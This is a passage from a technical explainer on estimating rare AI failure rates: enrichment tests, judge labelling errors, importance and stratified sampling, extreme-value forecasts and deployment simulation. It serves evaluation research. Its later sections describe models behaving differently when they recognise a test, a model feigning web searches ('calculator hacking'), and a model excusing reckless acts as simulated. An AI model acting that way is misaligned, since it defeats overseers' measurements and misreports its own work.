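Here 15% of flags are real failures, so the enrichment is 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.6-fold. If the false positive rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, 64% of flags would be real and the enrichment would be about 3.6-fold.

Evaluators need about 36,000 runs, 3.6 times as many, to get back to 80% power with the judge from the running example. A model that fails in 1 of 1,000 runs produces even fewer real flags, and a fivefold enrichment then looks like 1.3-fold. Detecting it takes about 20,000 runs with correct labels and nearly 120,000 with the judge's labels.

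### Using the whole ranking

A cut-off such as "the 500 most suspicious runs" ignores how the monitor ranked the runs on either side of it. Biologists had a similar problem when they ranked thousands of genes by how much their activity differed between, say, healthy and diseased tissue, and wanted to know whether the genes of one biological process were concentrated near the top. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that uses the full list. Evaluators can apply it to runs ranked by risk, with the failures in place of the gene set.

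The analyst goes down the list keeping a running sum that rises at each failure and falls at each harmless run. In the simplest version, each failure adds 1 divided by the number of failures, and each harmless run subtracts 1 divided by the number of harmless runs, so the sum ends at zero. The enrichment score is the sum's greatest distance from zero.

Suppose a monitor ranks ten runs and the failures are in positions 1, 2 and 5. The sum rises to 0.67 after the first two failures, drops to 0.38 after two harmless runs, reaches 0.71 at the third failure and then falls to zero. Three failures can occupy ten positions in 120 ways. The sum reaches at least 0.71 only in the ten arrangements with all three failures in the top five, so the one-sided p-value is 10/120, or 8.3%. For longer lists, analysts estimate the p-value by shuffling the labels many times.

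With equal steps, the score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Subramanian and colleagues found that it also gave high scores to gene sets that clustered near the middle of the list and had no biological relevance. They therefore gave more weight to genes more strongly related to the difference between tissues, which raised the p-value of one such set from 0.023 to 0.54. For AI runs, equal steps may sometimes be preferable, because a cluster of failures with middling risk scores could reveal a kind of failure that the monitor only partly detects.

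The rank-sum test is a simpler alternative. It counts the pairs in which a failure ranks above a harmless run, which is 19 of 21 in the ten-run example. Four of the 120 possible arrangements give a count of 19 or more, so the p-value is 3.3%. The test uses the positions of all the failures, while the running sum depends on the one point where it is furthest from zero. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, note that the rank-sum test closely approximates the result of shuffling ranked genes, so no shuffling is needed.

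Using the whole ranking works better than using a cut-off when many failures are somewhat high on the list and few are at the very top. In data from people with diabetes, the genes for one energy-producing process were only about 20% less active than normal. Subramanian and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008 for the running sum and 0.08 for a hypergeometric test with a cut-off. In the monitor example, suppose only three of the 20 failures are among the top 500 runs, but the failures are on average 30% of the way down the list. The p-value is 0.075 for the hypergeometric test and about 0.001 for the rank-sum test.

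A cut-off works better when the excess is confined to a group that evaluators could specify in advance. If five failures are among the top 500 runs and the other 15 are spread evenly over the rest, the average failure is 40% of the way down the ranking. The p-value is about 6% for the rank-sum test, over 10% for the running sum and 0.25% for the hypergeometric test. Evaluators should choose between the methods before seeing the results.

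### Runs that have to be shuffled together

All these tests assume that, without enrichment, every arrangement of failures is equally likely, which is not true when runs are correlated. Suppose the 10,000 runs are ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the group is the 500 replies to 50 prompts on one topic. Suppose also that the 20 failures come from four prompts, five from each, and that one of those prompts is in the group. The table of counts is the same as before, so the hypergeometric test still gives a p-value of 0.25%. But if evaluators shuffle whole prompts, at least one of the four lands in the group 19% of the time, and one is enough to put five failures there.

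Evaluators therefore need to keep all replies to a prompt and its paraphrases or translations together when they shuffle. If the topic's prompts also differ from the rest in length or difficulty, evaluators can limit the shuffling to prompts that are similar in those respects, so that these differences are not mistaken for an effect of the topic.

In gene studies, even weak correlation within a group can produce many false positives. Wu and Smyth simulated experiments in which no gene's activity differed between conditions, but 100 genes in the test set had a correlation of 0.05 with one another. A rank-sum test at the 5% level gave a false positive 41% of the time. The design effect for clustered runs explains this rate. With 100 members and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95 times what the test assumes. Random differences are therefore about 2.4 times as large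 as assumed and exceed the test's cut-off about 42% of the time. The review *Gene Set Analysis* also criticises such tests because they can pick out a set merely for having correlated genes.

Subramanian and colleagues avoid this by shuffling the tissue samples between the two conditions and then ranking the genes again, so genes whose activity rises and falls together still do so in the shuffled data. In 2009, Irizarry and colleagues proposed a simpler test that treats genes as independent. *The Limitations of Simple Gene Set Enrichment Analysis Assuming Gene Independence* (Tamayo, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2011) compared the two methods on 50 datasets. In one dataset on the pancreas, the simpler test found 570 of 1,368 gene sets significant at a false discovery rate of 5%, while the older method found 121 at a more lenient 25%. Tamayo and his coauthor Mesirov had helped develop the older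 method. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows which of the extra findings are false, but Wu and Smyth's simulation, in which every finding was false by design, supports the paper's concern about correlation.

Wu and Smyth also object to shuffling samples because it does not work with only a few samples and because it changes the hypothesis. Shuffling tests whether the genes are related to the condition at all, as well as whether the set stands out from other genes. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* describes their method, CAMERA, which estimates the average correlation within the set and multiplies the variance of the set's average by the resulting design effect. In the simulation, this reduced the false positive rate to just under 5%. An AI evaluation with too few prompts to shuffle could make a similar adjustment, but it would have little data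 to estimate the correlation.

### A judge that reacts to the group

Labelling errors hide enrichment when they are equally common in every group, but they can create false enrichment when their rates differ between groups. Suppose the model fails in 0.2% of runs everywhere, and the group being tested consists of runs with questions about the history of warfare. The judge catches 90% of failures in both groups, but it wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies about warfare and 1% of other harmless replies, because it reacts to any mention of weapons. In 10,000 runs, it flags about 16 of the 500 replies about warfare and 112 of the others. The hypergeometric test gives a p-value of 0.06%, which is lower than the p-value for the real fivefold enrichment with correct labels.

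A smaller difference can also mislead. If the false positive rate is 1.8% in the group and 1% elsewhere, a group with no excess failures will have about the same 1.6-fold excess of flags as a group with a real fivefold enrichment. The judge in the earlier study of agents with memory had a much larger gap between its two conditions.

The risk is particularly high when a monitor defines the group and the judge is a similar language model. If the two make the same mistakes, the judge's false flags will concentrate in the monitor's group, which will look like evidence that the monitor works.

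False enrichment also occurs in genetics. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* traced some false findings to a measurement bias related to gene length. CAMERA, a test that allows for correlation between genes, removed the false finding in all seven datasets tested but missed a true one in two of them. Allowing for correlation made the test more cautious but did not correct the measurements.

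### Separating the judge's errors from the model's

The simplest precaution is blind labelling, in which the judge does not see the monitor's score, the name of the test condition or anything else that reveals the group but is not needed to assess the reply. Evaluators can't hide a reply's topic or language, but they can translate harmless replies or add the suspect feature to them and count how often the verdict changes. A poor translation may itself cause errors.

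People can also check every flag without knowing which group it came from. In the monitor example, they would review about 118 runs and confirm about 18 failures, four or five of them in the group. Four failures in the group would give a p-value of 1.1%, and five would give 0.15%. This review raises power from 35% to about 75% and costs far less than running the model another 26,000 times. But the comparison will still mislead if the judge misses a larger share of failures in one group than in the other.

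When people cannot check every flag, evaluators can estimate the judge's error rates separately in each group and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to each, but this takes many labels. They need about 2,700 labelled harmless runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false positive rates of 1% and 1.8%. The group in the example has only 500 runs, so evaluators would have to generate more.

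A likelihood function can combine all this information. Suppose the judge flags *x* of *n* runs in a group. In separate calibration runs from the same group, it flags *a* of *m*₁ failures and *b* of *m*₀ harmless runs. With *f* for the group's flag rate, calculated from its failure rate and the judge's error rates as before, the likelihood is proportional to

*f*ˣ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ˣ × TPRᵃ(1 − TPR)^(*m*₁ − *a*) × FPRᵇ(1 − FPR)^(*m*₀ − *b*).

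Evaluators multiply the likelihoods of the two groups and find the failure rates and error rates that maximise the product. They then repeat the search with the two failure rates set equal. In large samples, the group's failure rate is significantly higher at the one-sided 5% level if its estimated rate is higher and twice the difference between the maximum log-likelihoods from the two searches exceeds 2.71. That cut-off is unreliable when there are only a few failures. Evaluators can instead simulate many datasets with equal failure rates and see how often a difference this large arises.

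Allowing the error rates to differ makes the test less likely to mislead but also less precise. In the monitor example, the true difference between the groups' failure rates is 0.84 percentage points. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the standard error of the estimated difference would be 0.70 points. With calibration on 1,000 labelled harmless runs per group, it is 0.86 points. Increasing the judged runs to 36,000 would then help less than expected, because calibration would account for about two-thirds of the remaining variance.

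### Searching through many possible groups

Evaluators often do not know in advance which group to test. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a program that searches every combination of known features, such as "female and has a doctorate", for groups in which a model makes unusually many errors. It gives each group the score

*α*(error rate in the group / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − *α*)(number of all examples / number in the group − 1).

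The first part raises the score of groups with a high error rate, the second lowers the score of small groups, and *α* sets the balance between them. SliceLine returns the groups with the highest positive scores, normally only those with at least 32 examples and at least 1% of the data. The group of 500 runs with a fivefold enrichment would score above zero only if *α* were more than 0.83.

SliceLine's score includes no significance test. An earlier program, SliceFinder, tested each group and controlled false discoveries, but Sagadeeva and Boehm thought its rules could hide the groups with the largest errors. They argue that false discoveries are unlikely because SliceLine reports only a few large groups, which users then inspect with the help of statistical tests. Significance tests alone don't solve the problem, however. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing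 Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods that look for significant patterns often return hundreds of thousands of them, even from small datasets.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS for checking such patterns before anyone reports them. Evaluators start with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divide the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, they calculate the difference in error rate between examples with and without each property. They then make decoys by randomly shuffling a property's labels among the examples. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original property but no real connection to the errors, so the decoys show how large a difference chance can produce.

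JANUS uses the decoys to set a cut-off for the size of the difference. With ten properties and 200 decoys, each decoy above the cut-off adds 10/200, or 0.05, to the expected number of false findings. The procedure picks the lowest cut-off at which the expected false findings are at most 10% of the properties selected. Six properties can therefore be selected together if no more than 12 decoys are above the cut-off. Each selected property must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction in the holdout set.

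Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a document made up of linked tables, and some questions required three lookups instead of one. It got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five involved the longer chain of lookups, so they are effectively one finding. The sixth was that the needed rows were near the ends of the tables, where the error rate was lower. A permutation test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 10% selected the same six, so the decoys had no advantage over a standard method here.

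JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on two public benchmarks. The model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, where each answer combines facts from several paragraphs, and 59 of 115 wrong on the shorter examples of LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and none passed the discovery stage. SliceLine still returned groups with high error rates on both benchmarks. One group on LongBench v2, defined by three conditions, had an error rate of 93%.

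A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how a search can exaggerate a pattern. Of 34 properties, 20 had a difference in error rate of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one had a larger difference than 95% of decoys. Examples with that property had an error rate 36 points lower than other examples in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set. The property's p-value was 0.8% before correction for the 34 properties and 28% after.

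As Repantis and colleagues acknowledge, these null results do not show that the model's errors are spread evenly. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% power only when the difference was about 37 points for the two smaller lists of properties and 47 points for LongBench v2.

JANUS can also report patterns that don't exist. On LongBench v2 errors shuffled to remove any real pattern, at least one property passed the discovery stage in 23% of repetitions and the holdout check in 8.5%. The rates for Benjamini-Hochberg were 4.6% and 1.4%. With 41 properties and only 100 decoys, a real property often has the largest difference by chance. Using 1,000 decoys lowered the rates for JANUS to 9.8% and 3.7%.

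The experiments concerned wrong answers, which made up 36% to 51% of the results, not harmful behaviour. Evaluators who look for enrichment among rare harmful runs have to adapt methods from genetics, linguistics and the analysis of ordinary errors. Requiring a 10-point difference would exclude the monitor example, in which failure rates of 1% and 0.16% differ by less than one point, so a minimum ratio would make more sense. Dividing the data also weakens the test when failures are rare. With 20 failures, each half of the runs has about ten, of which two or three are in the group. Three would give a p-value of about 1%, but two would give 9%.

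## How can failures too rare to sample directly be measured?

Enriched sampling can measure a rare failure with far fewer runs than random sampling when failures concentrate in a group of prompts that evaluators can identify in advance. Evaluators run the model more often on that group, which produces many more failures to base the estimate on. They then give each of those runs less weight, so the estimate still describes the model's usual prompts.

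### Running risky prompts more often

Suppose a cheap classifier scores a large pool of prompts before the model from the running example sees any of them, and marks 2% as risky. The model fails on 4.5% of the risky prompts and on about 0.01% of the ordinary ones (1 in 9,800). The overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, and 90% of failures come from risky prompts. Statisticians call the two groups strata. Assume again that the judge makes no mistakes. Evaluators estimate the failure rate as

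0.02 × (share of risky runs that fail) + 0.98 × (share of ordinary runs that fail).

The result is correct on average however they divide the runs, but its precision depends heavily on the division. With 10,000 runs, the options include:

| Runs on risky prompts | Runs on ordinary prompts | Average number of failures seen | Standard error (percentage points) | Effect of one ordinary failure on the estimate (percentage points) |
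|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (as in a random sample) | 9,800 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 136 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 226 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 9,500 | 500 | 428 | 0.044 | 0.196 |

The best division is about 7,000 runs for ordinary prompts and 3,000 for the rest, which is as precise as a random sample of about 50,000 runs. The split follows from the general rule that each group's runs should be proportional to its share of all prompts times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's failure rate. Ordinary prompts get most of the runs because they make up 98% of the pool, even though those runs produce less than one failure on average.

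The last division yields the most failures but the worst estimate, worse even than one from a random sample. About 95% of the time, the 500 ordinary runs contain no failure and the estimate is about 0.09%. The rest of the time they usually contain one, which counts as much as 931 failures on risky prompts and raises the estimate to 0.29%, almost three times the true rate.

The more common result, no failures among the ordinary runs, is also misleading. The estimated standard error for those runs is then zero, so the textbook 95% interval is about 0.082% to 0.098%, which excludes the true rate. For a lightly sampled group, evaluators should instead use the exact upper bound, which is 0.6% for 500 runs without a failure, and accept a much wider interval.

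The gain also depends on the share of failures that the classifier places in the risky group. If that group contained 99% of failures instead of 90%, the best division would give the same precision as 18 times as many random runs. If it contained half of them, the gain would be only 1.6-fold.

The judge in the running example would flag about 150 of the 3,000 risky runs, and four in five of those flags would be correct. It would also flag about 71 of the 7,000 ordinary runs, but on average fewer than one of these would be a real failure. If uncorrected, the flags on ordinary runs would add one percentage point to the estimate. People can check all 221 flags in a reasonable time, so enriched sampling works well with human review.

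The weights have to match the mix of prompts that the evaluators care about. If risky prompts make up 3% of real use instead of the assumed 2%, the true failure rate is 0.145%, and the estimate is about a third too low no matter how many runs are made.

### Drawing replies from an altered model

If a model fails on one reply in 10,000 to the same prompt, choosing prompts does not help, but evaluators can draw the replies from a different model that misbehaves more often and correct for the difference. This is importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of the target model that was more likely to comply with harmful requests.

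A language model assigns a probability to each successive word fragment, so evaluators who have the model can calculate the probability of any complete reply by multiplying these together. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the target model gives reply *x* to a certain request, *q*(*x*) for the altered copy's probability, and *h*(*x*) for the judge's label, which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are replies from the altered copy, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the target is

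(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

A harmful reply that the altered copy gives 1,000 times as often as the target counts as a thousandth of a failure. Suppose the target gives harmful replies with probability 1 in 10,000, the copy gives them with probability 1 in 10, and every harmful reply has a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 replies from the copy would then be harmful, and the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error would be about 13% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 555,000 replies for the same precision.

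Real gains are much smaller because the weights vary from reply to reply. Suppose the target has two kinds of harmful reply, each with probability 1 in 20,000, and the altered copy produces the first kind 10% of the time but the second no more often than the target does. In 500 replies, the second kind is absent 97.5% of the time, and the estimate is about half the true value. When it appears, it has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 20 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased only because a few very high results balance many low ones. The same problem arises when a failure occurs in a lightly sampled group of prompts.

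The ideal source would give only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target's harmful replies. Every weight would then equal the probability the evaluators want, and one reply would be enough. Nobody can build such a source without already knowing that probability. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to search a family of altered copies for the closest approximation. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies, but those replies resemble the target's less, so the weights vary more.

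Angell and colleagues tested the method on five models with the 313 harmful requests described earlier, comparing 1,000 replies per request from the altered copy with 10,000 from the target. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts when asked leading but harmless questions. The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling and used 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and the advantage was largest for the rarest behaviour. They report that 500 replies can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

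The comparison is weakest when the true probability is about 1 in 10,000. The 10,000 direct replies then contain one harmful reply on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. The main comparison left out every request for which direct sampling had found no harmful replies. These made up 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The method also gave much lower estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

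This method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators of commercial models don't have. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues also give a formula for longer conversations, which multiplies the weights for successive turns, but they did not test it. Multiplying the weights can make them vary enormously. If the ratio at each step were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then after 20 steps it would take about 87 weighted runs to give about as much information as one unweighted run, and after 50 steps it would take about 70,000. An agent's run can have hundreds of steps.

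### Searching for rare inputs

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), applied importance sampling to a model's inputs instead of its replies. It estimated the probability that a random input would make a small model produce a particular fragment. The models always chose the most probable next fragment, so all the randomness came from the input. Running 4.3 billion inputs gave reference values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,500 model calls, too few for direct sampling to produce most of these events even once.

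Importance sampling, which favoured inputs likely to trigger the chosen fragment, gave the best results. Activation extrapolation fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculated how much of that distribution lay in the region that would produce the fragment. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the behaviour. If a model misbehaves only in response to a phrase that no search finds, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero. Extrapolation doesn't need an example, but it depends on assumptions about how the model's internal values are distributed. A computer could easily recognise Wu and Hilton's targets, so their study did not need a judge.

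### Did three-quarters of requests really produce harm?

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed but does not correct the judge's errors. With enough replies, the estimate approaches the rate at which the judge flags replies to the request, rather than the rate at which the model fails. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct samples labelled by the same judge, so the agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the labels are correct.

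As described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B was judged to have answered 74% of requests harmfully at least once in 10,000 replies. If the judge wrongly flagged a random 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, the figure would be 63% even if no reply were harmful. Angell and colleagues list the judge's mistakes as a limitation, but they do not report having people check the flagged replies.

Their results for Olmo-3-7B provide a partial check. Under the same procedure, the judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests to that model. Even if all those flags were wrong, a judge that errs at random would have a false positive rate of about 1 in 51,000. At that rate, about 68% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B would still have produced at least one harmful reply. This assumes that the judge has the same false positive rate on both models, which may not be true.

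The share of requests flagged after fewer replies is also evidence against purely random errors. For random false flags to reach 74% of requests in 10,000 replies per request, they would have to occur about once in 7,400 replies, and 100 replies per request would then produce a flag for 1.3% of requests. In a test on 100 of the requests, the actual figure was 11%. Some requests therefore draw flags far more often than others, as one would expect if the model sometimes complies, although the judge might also repeatedly misread replies to certain requests.

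The claim that many requests have a small chance of a harmful reply therefore looks sound, but the exact figure of 74% is less well supported. The most doubtful cases are requests with only one or two flagged replies in 10,000. One confirmed harmful reply is enough to show that a request can produce one, so people could check the result by reading a few hundred replies.

### Rewording a request

A precise estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests without trying to break any safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude from one wording to another. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase.

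The highest of 25 estimates may be high partly by chance, so fresh replies were drawn from the target models. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one flagged reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. The effect is therefore real, but some paraphrases also softened the request. For example, one original request said the user wanted to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, while its paraphrase said only that the user wanted a refund.

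The average probability of failure across different wordings of a request can depend almost entirely on the worst wording. If 24 wordings each had a 1 in a million probability of failure and one had a 19% probability, the average would be 0.76%. Evaluators who tested one wording at random would have a 96% chance of choosing one that looked safe. They therefore need to know how the probability varies across requests, and especially how high it goes.

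### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer may test 1,000 queries and then receive 100,000 or more, some of them riskier than any in the test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) tries to predict how much riskier those queries will be. For each test query, it measures the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random reply to that query shows the behaviour. This is useful even when every sampled reply was harmless, because a test whose riskiest query has a probability of 1 in 100 is much more worrying than one whose riskiest query has a probability of 1 in a billion.

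The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood from much shorter records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Anthropic's researchers assumed one of them, the Gumbel distribution. They justified the choice partly by analogy with how a model's training error falls as computing power increases, and partly by the fit to their data.

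One method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the score that only 1 in *n* queries exceeds rises linearly with ln *n*. The method fits this line to the ten highest test scores, extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment, and converts the result back into a probability. Equivalently, −ln *p* for the riskiest of *n* queries falls as a power of *n*.

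Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Going from the riskiest of 100 queries to the riskiest of 1,000 therefore lowers the exponent of ten by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in queries lowers it by another third, the exponent would be 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.78 for the riskiest of 100,000. An exponent of 1.78 is a probability of about 1 in 60, roughly 170 times the highest in the test.

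The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries, so the researchers could compare their forecasts with known results. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

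Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than ones that are too high, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

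In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence containing a dangerous fact, because the probability that a model produces a given sentence can be found with only one calculation. A harmful answer worded differently did not count. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in the reply. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were right three times out of four about whether it would exceed 50%. Looking for a keyword is a crude test, since a refusal might also contain it.

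Anthropic's researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single query is very risky.

### When the extrapolation breaks

Ten scores is a small sample, so chance can affect the forecast. Suppose the riskiest query in the example with 1,000 queries happened to have a probability of 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. That threefold drop would reduce the forecast for 100,000 queries about fivefold, from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 310.

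When evaluators estimate the probabilities by sampling replies, chance can also produce a false trend. Suppose every query has the same probability of 1%, and evaluators sample 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries. The ten highest estimates will mostly be between 4% and 6%. A line fitted to them will forecast even higher probabilities in deployment, although no query is riskier than any other. Importance sampling could reduce this noise, and Angell and colleagues propose combining the two methods.

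A more serious problem arises when the riskiest queries in deployment fail for a different reason from the riskiest queries in the test. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including the phrase, while a deployment of 90,000 has an 83% chance. If the test misses the phrase, its ten highest scores all come from queries without it, and a line fitted to those scores can't predict the phrase's effect.

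The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Attackers who learn from each failed attempt break this assumption, as do users who find new uses for a more capable model. Anthropic's researchers did not test such changes. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, which they expect to work but have no data to support.

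### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can get more realistic prompts from its users' conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI cuts off a past conversation after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply in place of the old model's. A judge, GPT-5 with instructions for each behaviour, labels the new reply. After release, the same judge labels a sample of real replies, so OpenAI can check the forecast it made from the simulated replies.

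OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. OpenAI fixed its forecasts of behaviour rates for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Most forecasts for three releases were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate, and the paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

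In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 12 times (92%). OpenAI's standard test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 7 times (54%). Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard test 16 times.

The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time, which gives a one-sided p-value of 3.1% by the exact paired test described earlier. Three of the five concerned extremist content, for which the standard test had recorded no failures by any model and so predicted no change. If the extremism cases are excluded, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 cases and the standard test in 7, a difference that chance could easily explain. The extremism cases still show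 how little a small test can reveal about a rare behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that the new model would behave like its predecessor. On the accuracy measure they had chosen in advance, the simulation had a lower error for 11 of 20 behaviours but was not better on average (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer worried about sudden changes may care most about such behaviours, but cannot know in advance which ones will change that much.

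The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real software caused most of the largest errors. Comparing only simulated results removed this source of error and reduced the largest discrepancy to about 2.5-fold.

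OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues set a stricter requirement for finding a new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and used a Bonferroni correction to allow for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, the search is reliable only for behaviours that occur in at least about 1 in 35,000 conversations, or an average of 20 times in 700,000.

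The running example's rate of 1 in 1,000 is well above both limits, so there would be enough conversations, and the main difficulty would be the judge's accuracy. Using the same judge before and after release makes the forecasts comparable with later measurements, but both could contain the same errors. If half the judge's flags were wrong both times, the forecast could match the later measurement perfectly while both were twice the true rate.

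A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For such cases, Williams and colleagues suggest enriched sampling, which means sampling more of the conversations likely to produce failures and then correcting for their overrepresentation, but they have not tested it. The forecasts also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who do not share their data, and failure rates may differ in these groups.

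Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's private data, but they can replay public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the replayed conversations correctly showed which had the higher rate of a behaviour.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm under study. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge then tried to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. The judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original session,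 the code as it stood at the time, and a record of past tool responses. Without these aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

### When the model recognises a test

Realistic prompts also reduce an error that no number of runs can correct. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is

*r* × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (failure rate when it does not),

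where *r* is the share of test runs that it recognises. Suppose the model in the running example recognises 99% of test runs and never fails in those, but fails in 1 of 1,000 runs otherwise. Its measured failure rate is 1 in 100,000. It would pass a test of 2,995 runs without a failure 97% of the time. A million runs would produce about ten failures and a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 210,000 to 1 in 54,000. The extra runs would only make the evaluators more confident in a figure that is 100 times too low.

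Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. When asked to classify transcripts of its own runs, the model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

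A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes), 1.2% of runs in tests for cheating on tasks, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The last two figures correspond to about 54 and 21 conversations, a difference too large to be chance. The simulation therefore does not match real use exactly, though it is far closer than the tests are.

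Evaluations can also overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, because a model may take more risks when it believes that nothing real is at stake. Claude Mythos 5, for example, excused reckless acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The measured rate might still be accurate for real situations that happen to look artificial.

Correcting the measured failure rate for test recognition is rarely practical. If a model never fails when it recognises a test, evaluators could divide its measured rate by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the fraction of tests it recognises. A measured rate of 1 in 100,000 would then become 1 in 2,000 if the model recognises 98% of tests, 1 in 1,000 at 99%, and 1 in 100 at 99.9%. No current method can measure recognition that precisely, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Enriched sampling, importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts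 have the same problem if their prompts look like tests, since they estimate how the model behaves on those prompts.

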